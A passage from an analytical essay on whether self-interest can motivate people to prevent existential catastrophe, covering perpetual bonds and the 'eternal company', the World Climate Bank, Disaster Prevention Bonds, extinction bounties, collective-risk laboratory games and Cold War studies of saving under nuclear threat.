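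This result depends on capital that lasts for ever and nobody can add to, which describes land better than factories. In *Asset prices and incentives for climate policy* (Karp, Peri and Rezai, 2021), capital wears out at 6% a year, so the old have only 12% left to sell after a 35-year period. Climate policy can also lower the price of capital by reducing people's current income, which leaves them less to invest. The price falls in the model's baseline, which makes the usual assumption about how willing people are to postpone consumption.

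In this model, generations that choose selfishly still adopt a climate policy. If young and old have equal influence, they begin with a carbon tax of $11 a tonne, compared with $27 for a planner who also considers later generations. But most of the motive is the young generation's interest in its own old age, and that motive ends when they die. Changes in asset prices could have extended self-interest to later centuries, but they make little difference to the result in the published version, *Selfish Incentives for Climate Policy* (Karp, Peri and Rezai, 2024).

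These models also assume that climate damage never threatens humanity's existence. A homeowner who lets the lake get dirtier can still expect to find a buyer, though at a lower price. Extinction would leave no buyers, and people who think it is likely will pay less for assets whose income comes far in the future.

### How the eternal company is supposed to work

The eternal company applies the same idea to a firm's debts. Someone who borrows money expecting the world to end before repayment is betting on the end of the world, and the lender is betting against it. The holder of a perpetual bond makes the longest bet, because the payments stop only when the issuer fails. Managers whose task is to maximise the bond's price cannot control interest rates, but they can make the issuer less likely to fail. They should therefore try to prevent anything that would bring the company down, including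 human extinction.

Managers might prefer to pay themselves large salaries, so the proposal replaces their annual bonuses with generous pensions in the company's own perpetual bonds, which they lose if the company fails. The author expects such a company to choose low-risk businesses with steady income and to keep plenty of slack. While it is small, nearly all the danger to it will come from its own mistakes. As it grows, it can diversify, and later it may be able to reduce risks to the financial system, "e.g. through regulatory capture". It would have enough power to reduce extinction risk only once it was gigantic.

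The proposal writes the chance of default as a product:

P(D) = P(I) × P(S) × P(E)

where *I* is a failure peculiar to the company, *S* is a failure of the wider system and *E* is an existential catastrophe. But the product is the chance that all three happen, if they are independent, and any one of them would be enough to cause default. The correct formula is

P(D) = 1 − [1 − P(I)] × [1 − P(S)] × [1 − P(E)]

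If the three chances over some period are 10%, 5% and 1%, multiplying them gives a 0.005% chance of default, but the correct formula gives 15.4%.

The error also changes what the managers should do. On the product formula, halving any of the three risks halves the chance of default, so managers would gain as much from halving the risk of extinction as the risk of mismanagement. They could eliminate default by removing the risk of extinction alone. On the correct formula, removing the risk of extinction lowers the chance of default only from 15.4% to 14.5%, while removing the risk of mismanagement lowers it to 6%. Managers who want to protect their bonds will therefore put most of their effort into running the company well.

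### What a perpetual bond is worth

How much extinction matters to a bondholder depends on the interest rate as well as the risk of default. If a bond pays a coupon *c* every year, the interest rate is *r* and the yearly hazard of default is *h*, each payment is worth less than the one before by a factor of roughly 1 − r − h. Adding up all the payments gives a price of about

c / (r + h)

With an interest rate of 3%, a 1% hazard of ordinary default and a 0.1% hazard of extinction, the price is c/0.041, or 24.4 times the coupon. Ending the risk of extinction would raise the price to 25 times the coupon, a gain of about 2.5%. Ending the risk of ordinary default would raise it to 32.3 times the coupon, a gain of about 32%. The managers could get the same 2.5% gain by cutting the risk of ordinary default by a tenth, which is surely easier than ending the risk of extinction.

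The gain is even smaller if the extinction hazard ends later. At a rate of 4%, payments after year 100 make up only about 2% of the bond's value. A company with $100 billion of perpetual bonds outstanding would add $2.5 billion to their value by ending the hazard today, but only about $45 million by ending it from year 100 onwards. People who trade the bonds therefore have little reason to care about what happens after year 100, even though the bonds never mature.

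The interest rate matters more than how safe the company is. The table applies the same formula to other assets, with interest at 3% and an extinction hazard of 0.1% throughout. If an asset's income grows at a rate *g*, its price becomes c/(r + h − g).

| Asset | Price as a multiple of this year's income | Gain from ending the extinction hazard | Share of the value that comes after year 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
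| Perpetual bond, 1% ordinary default | 24 | 2.5% | 2% |
| Perpetual bond, no ordinary default | 32 | 3.3% | 5% |
| Income growing at 2% a year, 1% ordinary failure | 48 | 5% | 12% |
| Income growing at 2% a year, no ordinary failure | 91 | 10% | 33% |

An asset whose income grows with the economy, such as good land or a share in a successful firm, gives its owner twice as much reason to care about extinction as a bond with a fixed coupon. This is a problem for the eternal company. Commenters on the post doubted that a company's share price and bond price would respond very differently to threats to its survival. The author answered that bondholders want the company to avoid gambles because they suffer if it fails but don't share in its profits. This is an advantage of bonds when the company is considering a profitable but dangerous project. But a bond whose coupon rose with national income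 would have much the same advantage, and more of its value would come from the distant future.

Payments due after a catastrophe cannot motivate anyone, because no bondholder will be alive to collect them. The incentive must come entirely from the bond's price beforehand, which depends on what investors believe. If they ignore the risk of extinction, reducing it will not raise the price, and the managers will have no financial reason to try. The paper lists this as a doubt about the proposal. A later section discusses whether real bond prices reflect extinction risk.

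The pension adds less incentive than its size suggests. An executive with $20 million in the bonds would gain $500,000 if the company ended a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction. Even without the pension, an executive with 25 years left to live would benefit, because their chance of dying in a catastrophe would fall by about 2.5 percentage points, which is worth up to $250,000 at the usual value of a statistical life. The pension roughly triples the executive's stake, but one executive, or even a whole company, is unlikely to remove more than a tiny part of the risk.

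One commenter pointed out that executives and their heirs could sell their bonds. Being able to sell would not remove the incentive, because the price still depends on the company's prospects, but executives could sell before an unannounced problem becomes public. Requiring them to wait ten years after retiring would help with problems likely to surface in that time, but not with a danger that buyers will not recognise for 50 years.

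Other asset owners would also gain from the company's efforts. Karp and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's financial assets were worth more than $284 trillion in 2015. If they all responded like the bond in the first row of the table, ending the extinction hazard would have made their owners about $7 trillion richer. Many of these assets are short-term loans, which would respond less, so the true figure would be lower. An eternal company with $100 billion of bonds would collect $2.5 billion of that, one part in nearly 3,000, and the other owners would have contributed nothing. The author thinks eternal companies would find it easier to coordinate on AI safety than ordinary companies do. They might, if there were only a few and all of them were huge. But the figures suggest that existing owners lack a way to share the cost more than they lack a long enough horizon, and another company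 would have the same incentive to leave the cost to others.

The author acknowledges the proposal's weaknesses. One section of the post is titled "This is not a great idea", and the author has no experience in finance and does not plan to start such a company. The proposed route to influence, regulatory capture, is also a concern because it could lower the risk of default by winning the company a promise of government rescue. That would satisfy the bondholders without making the public safer.

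### Other designs

Several other proposals are meant to reward people now for reducing later risks. They differ in who pays and who can leave the cost to others.

| Design | Who pays | Who gains before any catastrophe | Where free riding returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eternal company | The company, out of income it could have kept in reserve | Its bondholders, if the bond price rises | Between the company and all other owners of long-lived assets |
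| Corporation that invests as if immortal | Present shareholders, who give up early profits | Shareholders who sell, if buyers value the later profits | Between corporations |
| World Climate Bank | Later generations, who inherit less ordinary capital | People who receive compensation today | Between countries |
| Disaster Prevention Bonds | The governments or donors that back them | Bondholders, if the bond price rises | Between bondholders, and between backers |
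| Extinction bounties | Violators and their insurers | Whoever reports a violation first | Between countries |

**Corporations as immortal investors.** Companies may already have a legal duty to plan for the distant future. Schwartz bases this claim, in *The Perpetual Corporation* (2012), on the statutes that create corporations. Delaware's, for example, gives a corporation "perpetual existence" unless its founding document provides otherwise. Schwartz infers that directors must plan for an endless future and should use a longer horizon and a lower discount rate than any mortal investor would. A corporation that did so could hold illiquid or volatile assets, and others could rely on it to keep its side of a long bargain. He expects the public to benefit too, because an immortal investor would look after natural resources.

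Schwartz recognises that managers, shareholders and creditors are all mortal. The shareholders' demands are probably the largest obstacle to long-term planning. A benefit of $1 million in 100 years is worth about $370,000 today at a discount rate of 1%, but only $455 at 8%. Investors who can earn 8% elsewhere will think a company that spends $300,000 to secure the benefit has wasted nearly all of that money, and its share price will fall. Schwartz gives examples of companies that take a long view, including some that have issued 100-year bonds, though the bonds show only that a company is willing to borrow for that long.

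Even a court that accepted the argument would be enforcing a duty to increase the corporation's own wealth over the long run, not a duty to protect humanity. Extinction would end that wealth, so directors would have some reason to prevent it, but only in proportion to their company's small share of what everyone stands to lose.

**Borrowing from later generations.** The philosopher John Broome and the economist Duncan Foley (2016) try to give people today a reason to accept climate policy by compensating them. *A World Climate Bank* illustrates the problem with two islands. Smoke from Windward Island blows onto Leeward Island. If the wind is too strong for the Leeward Islanders to send anything back, they cannot pay their neighbours to stop. But if the Windward Islanders regularly float gifts downwind, they can cut their smoke a little, keep some of the gifts as compensation, and leave both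 islands better off.

The present generation leaves its successors roads and cities as well as greenhouse gases. It could build fewer roads and more wind farms while consuming as much as before. Later generations would then inherit less ordinary capital but a better climate. To do this, Broome and Foley propose a new World Climate Bank that would sell very long-term bonds. Investors who bought them would put less money into ordinary projects. The bank would spend the proceeds on cutting emissions and on compensating those who would otherwise lose, including owners of coal and oil reserves.

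The compensation does not require today's people to care about their successors, or even plan to leave them anything. Suppose generation A harms generation C and dies before C is born, while generation B overlaps with both. B can support A in old age and later receive support from C. Larger pensions for A then amount to a payment from C, passed on by B.

A government could also borrow to pay for protection against extinction. If the US government funded Shulman and Thornley's $400 billion package with a perpetual loan at 3%, each American would owe about $35 a year instead of about $1,200 at once. For someone with 40 years left, those payments are worth about $820 today, so later taxpayers would cover a little under a third of the bill. If a project will bring no benefit for 100 years, the government could borrow to cover the interest until then, so that nobody alive today would pay anything.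 After a century, the debt would have grown to $7.7 trillion. If the economy had grown at 2% a year, that would be 3.7% of a year's GDP, up from 1.4% at the start.

This depends on lenders in every decade expecting other lenders to follow them. Broome and Foley note that bond markets regard 50 years as a long term, whereas climate change unfolds over 200 to 400 years, so they want bonds that run for perhaps 300. Repeatedly refinancing shorter loans would require as much trust as one very long loan. The bank would pay interest out of carbon taxes and a share of national revenues. To discourage countries from free riding by withdrawing and leaving the rest with the debt, they would make membership in the bank a condition of belonging to bodies such as the World Trade Organization.

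Financing the project with debt removes present people's reason to object to it but gives them no reason to want it. A selfish voter is indifferent if both the benefit and the cost are a century away. That indifference may be enough when a few altruists are campaigning for the project and nobody is losing money, but it would not be enough to start the campaign.

In a response also titled *A World Climate Bank*, the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius doubts that reform needs to be in everyone's interest. Universal suffrage wasn't in everyone's interest, but it succeeded because enough powerful people and organisations supported it. He also asks why rich governments couldn't buy out the fossil fuel industry themselves. Unlike a bank, which can only offer money, they could lower the price by threatening the industry with nationalisation or hostile laws.

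Arrhenius has a further objection that matters more for extinction than for climate change. To say that a policy requires no sacrifice from anyone, one has to compare how the same people fare with and without it, but climate policy affects who will be born and how many. With extinction, the later generations who are supposed to repay the loan exist only if the policy works or humanity is lucky, so it is hard to say that they are better off than they would have been. Lenders can still decide whether to lend in the usual way, because they need only expect that somebody will probably be there to repay them.

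*World targets in megadeaths* (2023) proposes "Disaster Prevention Bonds", which would reward investors only if no catastrophe of any kind occurred for a sustained period. Bondholders would have a reason to find out which dangers were most serious and how to prevent them, and to change course as the dangers changed, so the bonds' backers would not need to know this themselves. The proposal responds to a survey in which 89 forecasters with good records gave a 9% chance that an event would kill at least a tenth of humanity before 2100.

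Suppose a government sells bonds that pay $438 billion in 50 years if no such disaster has occurred. At 3% interest, a guaranteed payment of that size is worth $100 billion today. With a 9% risk of disaster, investors should pay $91 billion for the bonds. If they then spend $1 billion on measures that cut the risk to 8%, the bonds rise to $92 billion and the investors break even. In effect, the government has bought $1 billion of prevention for $1 billion and paid only for measures that worked.

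But this works only if a single investor holds the whole $91 billion. With 100 equal investors, each would gain $10 million from the measures but would rather someone else paid for them. They could form a company to act together, or a large holder could buy out the rest, though small holders would be tempted to keep their bonds and wait for the price to rise. Investors might also just wait for the payment, since on these figures they have a 91% chance of receiving $438 billion without preventing anything.

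The promised payment would become absurdly large over very long periods. To be worth $100 billion today, a payment due in 300 years would have to be about $710 trillion. A series of 50-year bonds would be more practical, but each issue would reward only what reduces risk within its own 50 years, unless investors expected later governments to keep issuing them. The backers would also have to fund the payments, and a country that backed the bonds by itself would be paying for everyone's safety.

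**Fines paid to informers.** Extinction Bounties, a website that describes its proposals as exploratory, proposes paying people to expose dangerous research, above all the development of unsafe AI. Anyone who broke the rules would owe an enormous fine, which would go to the first person to reveal the violation. Laboratories would have to carry insurance against the fines. To avoid large payouts, insurers would audit laboratories closely and refuse to cover the reckless ones.

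Unlike every other design in the table, this one pays individuals within months and requires nobody to value the distant future. It also addresses free riding, because a worker who reports a dangerous project still protects everyone but also receives a fortune that nobody else shares. Secrecy would become difficult because any colleague could be an informer.

Under the website's proposal, fines would match the expected harm. For a 1% chance of killing all Americans, the fine would be $34 trillion, which no insurer could pay. Insurers would either refuse all cover, which would amount to a ban, or limit their payouts, in which case the fine would no longer reflect the harm. The proposal would also leave the definition of a violation somewhat vague. This would make it harder for laboratories to stay just within the rules, but with rewards this large it would also invite false or premature accusations.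 An informer might make even more money by demanding payment to keep quiet.

Bounties can deter only dangers that people create and others can detect. They offer nothing to a person who tracks asteroids or prepares for a natural pandemic. They also need a state that will keep collecting the fines, even from firms important to its economy. A country that refused to take part could attract the laboratories driven out of other countries, and the website calls the international side secretly the hardest part. Governments would still have to solve free riding among themselves, because the reward to the informer solves it only among colleagues.

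## Experiments on shared catastrophe and on future generations

Researchers had climate change in mind when they designed most of the laboratory games about shared danger, but the rules fit any disaster that a group can prevent only by acting together.

### Raising the stated risk

The standard experiment on shared catastrophe comes from Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008), in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*. Six players start with €40 each. In each of ten rounds, every player pays €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reaches €120 by the end, the players keep whatever they have left, and the €120 pays for a newspaper advertisement about climate change. If the fund falls short, they lose everything they have left with a probability of 10%, 50% or 90%, depending on the group. The players know this probability from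 the start.

A fair share of the target is €20. The table compares what a player keeps if everyone pays that share with what a player can expect to keep if nobody pays anything.

| Chance of loss if the group fails | Kept if everyone pays €20 | Expected if nobody pays | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |

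Groups did better when the risk was higher, as the LessWrong commenter would have predicted. The failures at the two lower risk levels are not evidence of irrationality, because at 10% a player who paid a fair share would have spent €20 to avoid an expected loss of €4, and at 50% paying and not paying were worth the same on average. Only the 90% groups had a clear financial reason to succeed, and half of them still failed, most by a small margin.

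Ordinary free riding does not explain this very well. A player who expects the other five to contribute €100 should contribute the last €20, because the alternative is a 10% chance of keeping €40. But a player earns more if the others cover the gap. If one player gives nothing and the other five give €24 each, the free rider keeps €40 and the others keep €16 each, which is still four times what they could expect if nobody had paid. So each player has a reason to hold back early on and see whether the others will contribute more. A group that does this for too long cannot catch up, because six players can add at most €24 in a round. If the group has less than €96 before the last round, it has already failed.

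A newer experiment by Manfred Milinski and Stefania Innocenti, *Climate extreme events and climate change are enforced by extortionate freeriders*, added smaller losses during the game. Some groups suffered simulated extreme weather unless they had contributed enough to avoid it. Many of these groups suffered losses, yet they reached the final target only as often as groups that faced no such events. Max Planck Society's *‘Extortionate’ free riders undermine climate protection* presents this as evidence against the common belief that people will act once they feel the damage. The result also counts against the hope that a small disaster would frighten people into preventing a large one, though losing a few euros in a game is a very mild warning.

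*Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* found better outcomes when players could tell one another how they felt and what they expected. Communication had no effect on committed free riders. It improved outcomes because willing contributors tolerated a shortfall for longer and did not give up as failure approached.

Milinski and colleagues' game also contains a version of the dead-anyway effect. In a group that is going to fail, a €20 contribution costs the giver €18 on average when the chance of loss is 10%, but only €2 when it is 90%, because the giver would probably have lost the money anyway. A higher risk therefore makes contributing both cheaper and more useful, and the experiment cannot separate these effects. The game has no competing-risks effect, because reaching the target removes the whole danger and no other danger follows. These conditions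 are close to the best possible for the commenter's claim, but self-interest was still enough for only half the groups to reach the target.

### Not knowing how much is enough

Every group in that game knew that €120 would save it, but nobody knows how much safety research would prevent a catastrophe from AI, or how much monitoring would stop an engineered pandemic. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) tested what happens when players do not know how much prevention is enough.

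The experimenters put 400 students at the University of Magdeburg into groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten poker chips at €0.10 each and up to ten at €1 each. Every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15. In some groups, a computerised wheel set the loss at between €10 and €20 after the players had decided how many chips to buy. In others, the wheel set the threshold at between 100 and 200 chips.

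| What the players did not know | Average chips bought by a group | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 150.9 | 8 of 10 |
| The size of the loss | 155.5 | 10 of 10 |
| The threshold | 77.2 | 0 of 10 |
| Both | 79.9 | 0 of 10 |

Sixteen of the 20 groups that did not know the threshold bought so few chips that they were certain to lose. The other four reduced the chance of loss to between 80% and 93%, but they also lost when the wheel stopped.

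The value of one more chip explains the difference. If the threshold is 150 and the group has 149, the next chip costs its buyer €1 and saves that buyer €15. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each chip beyond the hundredth lowers the chance of loss by one percentage point, which is worth 15 cents to each player. Every chip also pays each player 5 cents, so the buyer gets back 20 cents for €1, while the group as a whole gets €2. Buying a chip is therefore still worthwhile for the group but not for the buyer, and an ordinary donor to a programme against extinction is in the same position. Uncertainty about the size of the loss does not weaken the buyer's incentive in this way, because the loss still averages €15 and the last chip still prevents all of it.

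Before buying chips, each player could propose a group target and pledge a contribution, both non-binding. Players who did not know the threshold pledged more than those who did, but bought fewer chips. They proposed a target of about 166 chips on average, pledged about 16 each, and bought about eight. When the threshold was known, 98% of players bought at least as many chips as they had pledged, and the only two failures each came from one player who bought fewer.

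The players were not entirely selfish, however. A selfish player who did not know the threshold would have bought no chips, but only about 30% bought none. Slightly more bought just the ten cheap chips, which cost each of them a net 50 cents and gave the other nine players a total of €4.50. Many people will help the group when it costs them little, but this help was too small to avert the loss.

*On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, a later paper by Barrett and Dannenberg, found that cooperation breaks down sharply at about the level of uncertainty that theory predicts. With the payoffs of the first experiment, the last chip is worth its price to a selfish buyer only if the range of possible thresholds is less than about 16 chips wide, and in that experiment the range was 100.

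*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (2025) tested whether an early warning signal could narrow the range of possible thresholds enough to increase cooperation. A signal that placed the threshold to within 10% did so, though not reliably, and one that placed it to within 30% did not help. The same paper reports that people do more when they face an uncertain threshold than when they face none, so knowing that a threshold exists has some value even if nobody can locate it. Estimates of what spending would achieve against existential risks differ by far more than 30%, and forecasts would have to improve enormously before a selfish person would pay for prevention unprompted.

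### Rewards that come late or go to others

The benefits of prevention may also come after the people who pay for it have died. *DELAYED GRATIFICATION HURTS CLIMATE CHANGE COOPERATION* (Jacquet et al., 2013) describes an experiment on the effect of such a delay. Players in groups of six again had €40 each and a shared target of €120, and their contributions paid for climate advertising. Groups that reached the target earned a further €45 per player, and groups that missed it had a 90% chance of losing that sum.

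Max Planck Society's *People don't put a high value on climate protection* (2013) reports that when players would receive the €45 the next day, seven of ten groups reached the target, and the average group contributed €108. When they would have to wait seven weeks, four of ten groups succeeded, and the average was €83. In the last version, the researchers instead spent the €45 on planting oak trees, which would absorb carbon dioxide and supply timber for later generations. None of the 11 groups reached the target. The average group contributed €57, and the best contributed €116.

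The seven-week result is hard to explain by ordinary impatience. Even at a discount rate of 33% a year, the average that Growiec and Prettner cite from experiments, €45 in seven weeks is worth about €43 today. Luck is a reasonable explanation, because with ten groups in each version, chance would produce a difference as large as seven against four more than a third of the time.

The result of the oak-tree version is harder to attribute to luck and is more informative about motives. A selfish player would have contributed nothing, but players contributed €9.50 each on average, a little over half of what they gave when the reward was their own and came the next day. This suggests that self-interest accounted for roughly half the giving, and that removing it was enough to make every group fail.

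I would not rely on the exact proportion. Some players may have paid because they wanted the advertising, which people would see within weeks, and would have paid even with no oak trees on offer. The trees' benefits also come decades later and go to other people, so we cannot tell from the experiment whether players minded the delay or cared less about the beneficiaries.

The drop may not be fixed. Hurlstone, Price and colleagues found in *Activating the legacy motive mitigates intergenerational discounting in the climate game* that people give more weight to later generations when reminded of the legacy they will leave. Jacquet is also fairly hopeful about her own result. Her players were anonymous and could not reward or punish one another, so they had no reputation to protect.

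### Voting on what to leave behind

In the oak-tree game, a group could fail even when most of its members wanted to help. In *Cooperating with the future*, Hauser, Rand and colleagues looked for a rule that would let the majority prevail.

In their game, groups of five, called generations, play in sequence. The first generation starts with a common pool of 100 units, and each member may take up to 20, which the experimenters exchange for money. If the group takes 50 or fewer in total, the pool refills for the next generation; otherwise, every later generation gets nothing. After each generation there is an 80% chance of another. Later generations cannot repay earlier ones, so a selfish player takes 20 units whatever the others do.

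Most players were not selfish. When everyone chose freely, 68% took no more than ten units, their fair share of the sustainable amount. Even so, only four of the 18 pools that went on to a second generation were still full, and none lasted to the fourth generation. In most of the failed groups, a minority took so much that the others' restraint could not save the pool.

The researchers then asked each player to vote on how much everyone should take, and gave all five players the median amount. If three people vote for ten units and two vote for 20, the median is ten, so everyone takes ten and the pool refills. All 20 pools in this version survived until their games ended.

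A simple calculation shows how much voting can improve on free choice. Suppose, for simplicity, that under free choice one person who takes more than ten units is enough to ruin a pool. If 68% of people are willing to take ten or fewer, a random group of five contains only such people about 15% of the time. It contains at least three of them, enough to control the median vote, 81% of the time. The same people would therefore save the pool more than five times as often if they voted.

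Voting also changed what people chose, because nobody had to fear being the only one to take less. The share who asked for ten units or fewer rose from 68% to 88%. At 88%, a group of five has a cooperative majority 99% of the time.

The vote has to bind everyone to protect the pool reliably. In another version, three members followed the median of their own votes while the other two took what they liked. If the three voters and one of the others take ten each and the last person takes 20, the total is 60 and the pool is lost. In simulations based on the players' actual decisions, 84% of pools survived 15 generations when the vote bound everyone, compared with 1.5% when it bound only three. Hauser and colleagues compare the partial vote to the Kyoto Protocol, the climate treaty that set limits for only some countries.

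They also varied the chance that another generation would follow, which bears on the argument that a high risk of extinction weakens the motive to protect the future. Lowering the chance from 80% to 60% cuts the average number of later generations who could use the pool from four to one and a half, so saving it does much less good. Yet the share of pools that survived under voting fell by less than five percentage points for each ten-point fall in that chance, so players who cared about their successors seemed to be little affected by the prospect of having fewer of them.

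The amount each player had to give up to help made more difference. When the researchers lowered the safe limit on a generation's withdrawals from 50 units to 30, each player had to give up 14 units instead of 10, and the survival rate fell by about 29 percentage points.

### Replications and larger groups

In *Voting Sustains Intergenerational Cooperation, Even When the Tipping Point Threshold is Ambiguous*, Balmford, Marino and Hauser (2023) repeated the experiment with 415 online workers and a safe limit of 40 units. Without a vote, 16.7% of generations left behind a full pool, compared with 87.5% with a vote.

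Their simulations separate the effect of counting votes from the effect of voting on behaviour. Applying the median rule to the choices people had made without a vote raised the success rate from 19% to 33%. Letting people know they were voting raised it to 90%. Most of the gain therefore came from people changing their choices, unlike in the calculation above, where most of it came from counting votes. This is because only about half of these players held back without a vote, so a majority was far from certain until voting led more of them to do so.

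In other groups, Balmford and colleagues told players only that the limit was somewhere between 30 and 50 units. Voting still saved the pool 84.6% of the time, in contrast to the collapse in Barrett and Dannenberg's groups. But the real limit was always 40, the middle of the range, so a group that took 40 units counted as a success even though it would have destroyed the pool if the limit had been 35. The result therefore shows that voting keeps people near the middle of the range, but not that they would take less to leave a margin of safety.

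Punishment is a weaker substitute for voting. Lohse and Waichman (2020), in *The effects of contemporaneous peer punishment on cooperation with the future*, used a similar game in which members of a generation could punish one another, and found it only partly successful. Chang, Kristensen and colleagues (2021), in *Having a stake in the future and perceived population density*, gave some players a 50% chance of inheriting the pool themselves, and these players left more in it. The effect disappeared when the researchers played a recording of people chatting. They suggest that the noise made the group seem larger and each player's chance of benefiting seem smaller, which would weaken the selfish motive to leave more.

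Real populations are much larger than any laboratory group, and size affects individual effort and voting in opposite ways. In Barrett and Dannenberg's game with an unknown threshold, one player who buys ten expensive chips after the group has reached 100 lowers the chance of loss by ten percentage points. If the range of possible thresholds grew in proportion to the number of players, the same effort by one of 340 million people would lower the chance by about three in a billion. Even if the loss meant death, that reduction would be worth only about three cents to someone who values their own life at $10 million.

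When most people are willing to hold back, a larger group is more likely to have a cooperative majority. If 68% are willing, a random group of 101 has such a majority more than 99.9% of the time. Without a vote, the same group would almost certainly destroy its pool. If the willing took ten units each and the rest took 20, the average would be 13.2, well above the sustainable ten. This supports the case for taxes over gifts. It also goes further than the argument from self-interest, because these players voted to give up money for a benefit none of them would share.

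They gave up very little, though. In Balmford and colleagues' version, a player who took eight units instead of 20 lost 60 cents. Balmford and colleagues cite research suggesting that the size of the stakes has little effect on how people play, but that research includes comparisons at stakes of about a dollar and cannot show how people would vote on a $1,000 tax. Survival fell when the sacrifice rose from ten units to 14, which suggests that the majority could disappear if the sacrifice were large enough.

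The same caution applies to the games about shared catastrophe, where the worst outcome was going home with no winnings. Barrett and Dannenberg gave every player an extra €20 so that nobody could lose their own money. People might gamble more freely with money they have just received than with their lives. Players also accepted the stated odds because the experimenter set them. Outside the laboratory, people disagree about whether the danger exists.

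The later generations in the pool games were other paid participants, so players who spared the pool were helping strangers who were already alive. Only the oak trees would have benefited people not yet born, and no group paid enough to plant them. Even in that case, the outcome would not have determined whether anyone existed, as extinction would.

### Binding later generations

Voting preserves the pool only if every generation votes to protect it, since one selfish majority ends it for good. If each generation has a 99% chance of protecting it, the pool has about an 86% chance of surviving 15 generations and a 37% chance of surviving 100.

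Halali and Perez (2025), in *Binding the future boosts intergenerational sustainability*, tested a longer-lasting rule, which allows the present generation to commit later ones to keep cooperating. Players widely supported the rule even though it had costs. The models of overlapping generations could not explain why a founder would build a long-run purpose into an institution, but these players were willing to do something of the kind. However, the experimenters enforced the rule in the game, whereas a later parliament can usually repeal what an earlier one enacted.

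## How people who expect catastrophe save, work and campaign

During the Cold War, researchers could study people who feared for their lives and not just for their winnings. Russett and Slemrod (1992), in *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings*, cite Gallup polls in which 52% of Americans at the end of 1983 put the chance of a world war within ten years at 50% or more. By 1989 the figure was 29%. Economists studied whether people who expected a war saved less, and psychologists studied why so few of them tried to prevent it.

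### Saving under the threat of nuclear war

Most people save for their old age or for their heirs, and a nuclear war could kill both them and their heirs. Slemrod (1982), in *Post-War Capital Accumulation and the Threat of Nuclear War*, therefore expected Americans to save less when the danger seemed greater. Pollsters had not asked the same question about war over a long enough period, so he used the Doomsday Clock as his measure of perceived danger. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* moves the clock's hands closer to midnight when its editors think nuclear war is more likely. Between 1948 and 1979, the clock ranged from two to twelve minutes before midnight.

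Slemrod compared the Doomsday Clock with the share of income that American households and companies saved, allowing for changes in income, wealth and unemployment. A move from twelve minutes to midnight to two was associated with a fall of 1.7 percentage points in the saving rate, which averaged 10.2% over the period. He also multiplied the danger by the size of the Soviet arsenal, because a war in 1979 would probably have killed more people than one in 1950. On that measure, moving the clock from nine minutes to four would have lowered the saving rate by 3.9 points at 1979 levels of weaponry, compared with about 0.8 points using the clock alone.

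The editors changed the clock only eight times in those 32 years, so Slemrod was comparing a few long stretches of postwar history that differed in many other ways. The number of Soviet weapons also grew greatly over the period, so the second measure could reflect anything else that changed steadily. He tried four measures of the threat, and three still had an effect when he controlled for the age of the population, taxes and defence spending, but he did not regard the evidence as decisive.

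If fear of nuclear war reduces saving, people should also save less in countries where that fear is more common. Slemrod (1988), in *Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving*, tested this using data from 1981 to 1984 for 20 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. He measured fear by the share of people in each country who told Gallup that a world war within ten years was at least as likely as not. He controlled for income growth, the proportions of old and young people, the generosity of public pensions and the share of older men still working. He found that a country where the fearful share was ten percentage points higher had a saving rate 4.1 percentage points lower. The version published in 1990 under the same title covers 19 countries and gives the same figure.

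The estimate changes a good deal with the method.

| Method | Change in the saving rate when the fearful share is ten points higher |
|---|---|
| No controls, larger countries count for more | −2.5 points |
| Controls, larger countries count for more | −4.1 points |
| The same, without the United States | −4.3 points |
| Controls, each country counts in proportion to its population | −4.4 points |
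| Controls, every country counts equally | −2.2 points, not statistically significant |

The United States had the highest fear and one of the lowest saving rates, but the result does not depend on including it. The result does depend on giving large countries more weight, which Slemrod did because a national average is more reliable when it covers more people. Still, 20 countries is a small sample for a comparison with six explanatory variables.

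An effect of 4.1 points is also too large to be believable. A ten-point difference in the fearful share means that one more person in ten expects a war. If only those people saved less, each would have to cut their saving by 41% of income, going from the sample average of about 15% to spending about 26% more than they earn. The effect is still hard to explain if everyone else in a fearful country is a little more worried too. In the model that Slemrod used in 1982 to check whether his results were plausible, raising *everyone's* chance of dying in a nuclear war before old age by ten percentage points lowers saving by only 0.8 to 3.1 points.

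The end of the Cold War provides another check, because the fearful share of Americans fell by 23 points between 1983 and 1989. If each point of fear lowered saving by 0.41 points, the American saving rate should have risen by more than nine points, roughly doubling. Private saving fell instead. Other influences may have pushed it down, but they would have had to be enormous to hide an effect of that size.

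Surveys of individuals avoid the problem of comparing whole countries or eras. Using telephone interviews from April and October 1990, Russett and Slemrod found that people who were more afraid of nuclear war were less likely to be saving and more likely to be drawing down their savings. They also planned to save less. These differences remained after controls for many demographic, economic and psychological characteristics, although controls cannot rule out every difference in temperament. Research from the 1980s linked anxiety about nuclear war to low self-esteem, drug use and a sense of having little support from others, any of which could make it harder to save.

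Huntington disease, a fatal hereditary disorder of the nervous system, provides cleaner evidence that people who expect shorter lives invest less in the future. The child of a parent with the disease has a 50% chance of inheriting the mutation that causes it. *Limited Life Expectancy, Human Capital and Health Investments* (Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey, 2013) compared people with and without the mutation who had all started with this risk. Those with the mutation completed less education and job training. The paper estimated that a 10% shorter life expectancy reduces demand for college by about 10%. Early symptoms might account for part of the gap, but a gloomy temperament does not affect who inherits the mutation.

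These studies make it likely that the fear of nuclear war reduced saving, as the argument from impatience predicts, though probably by much less than Slemrod's comparison of countries implies. But Growiec and Prettner's paradox also requires people to do less to prevent the disaster, and saving rates don't show whether they did. A worried family that stops paying into a savings account may buy a new car, give the money to a peace campaign or, as Slemrod mentions, build a bomb shelter, and the saving rate falls in each case.

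### Risky sex and other causes of death

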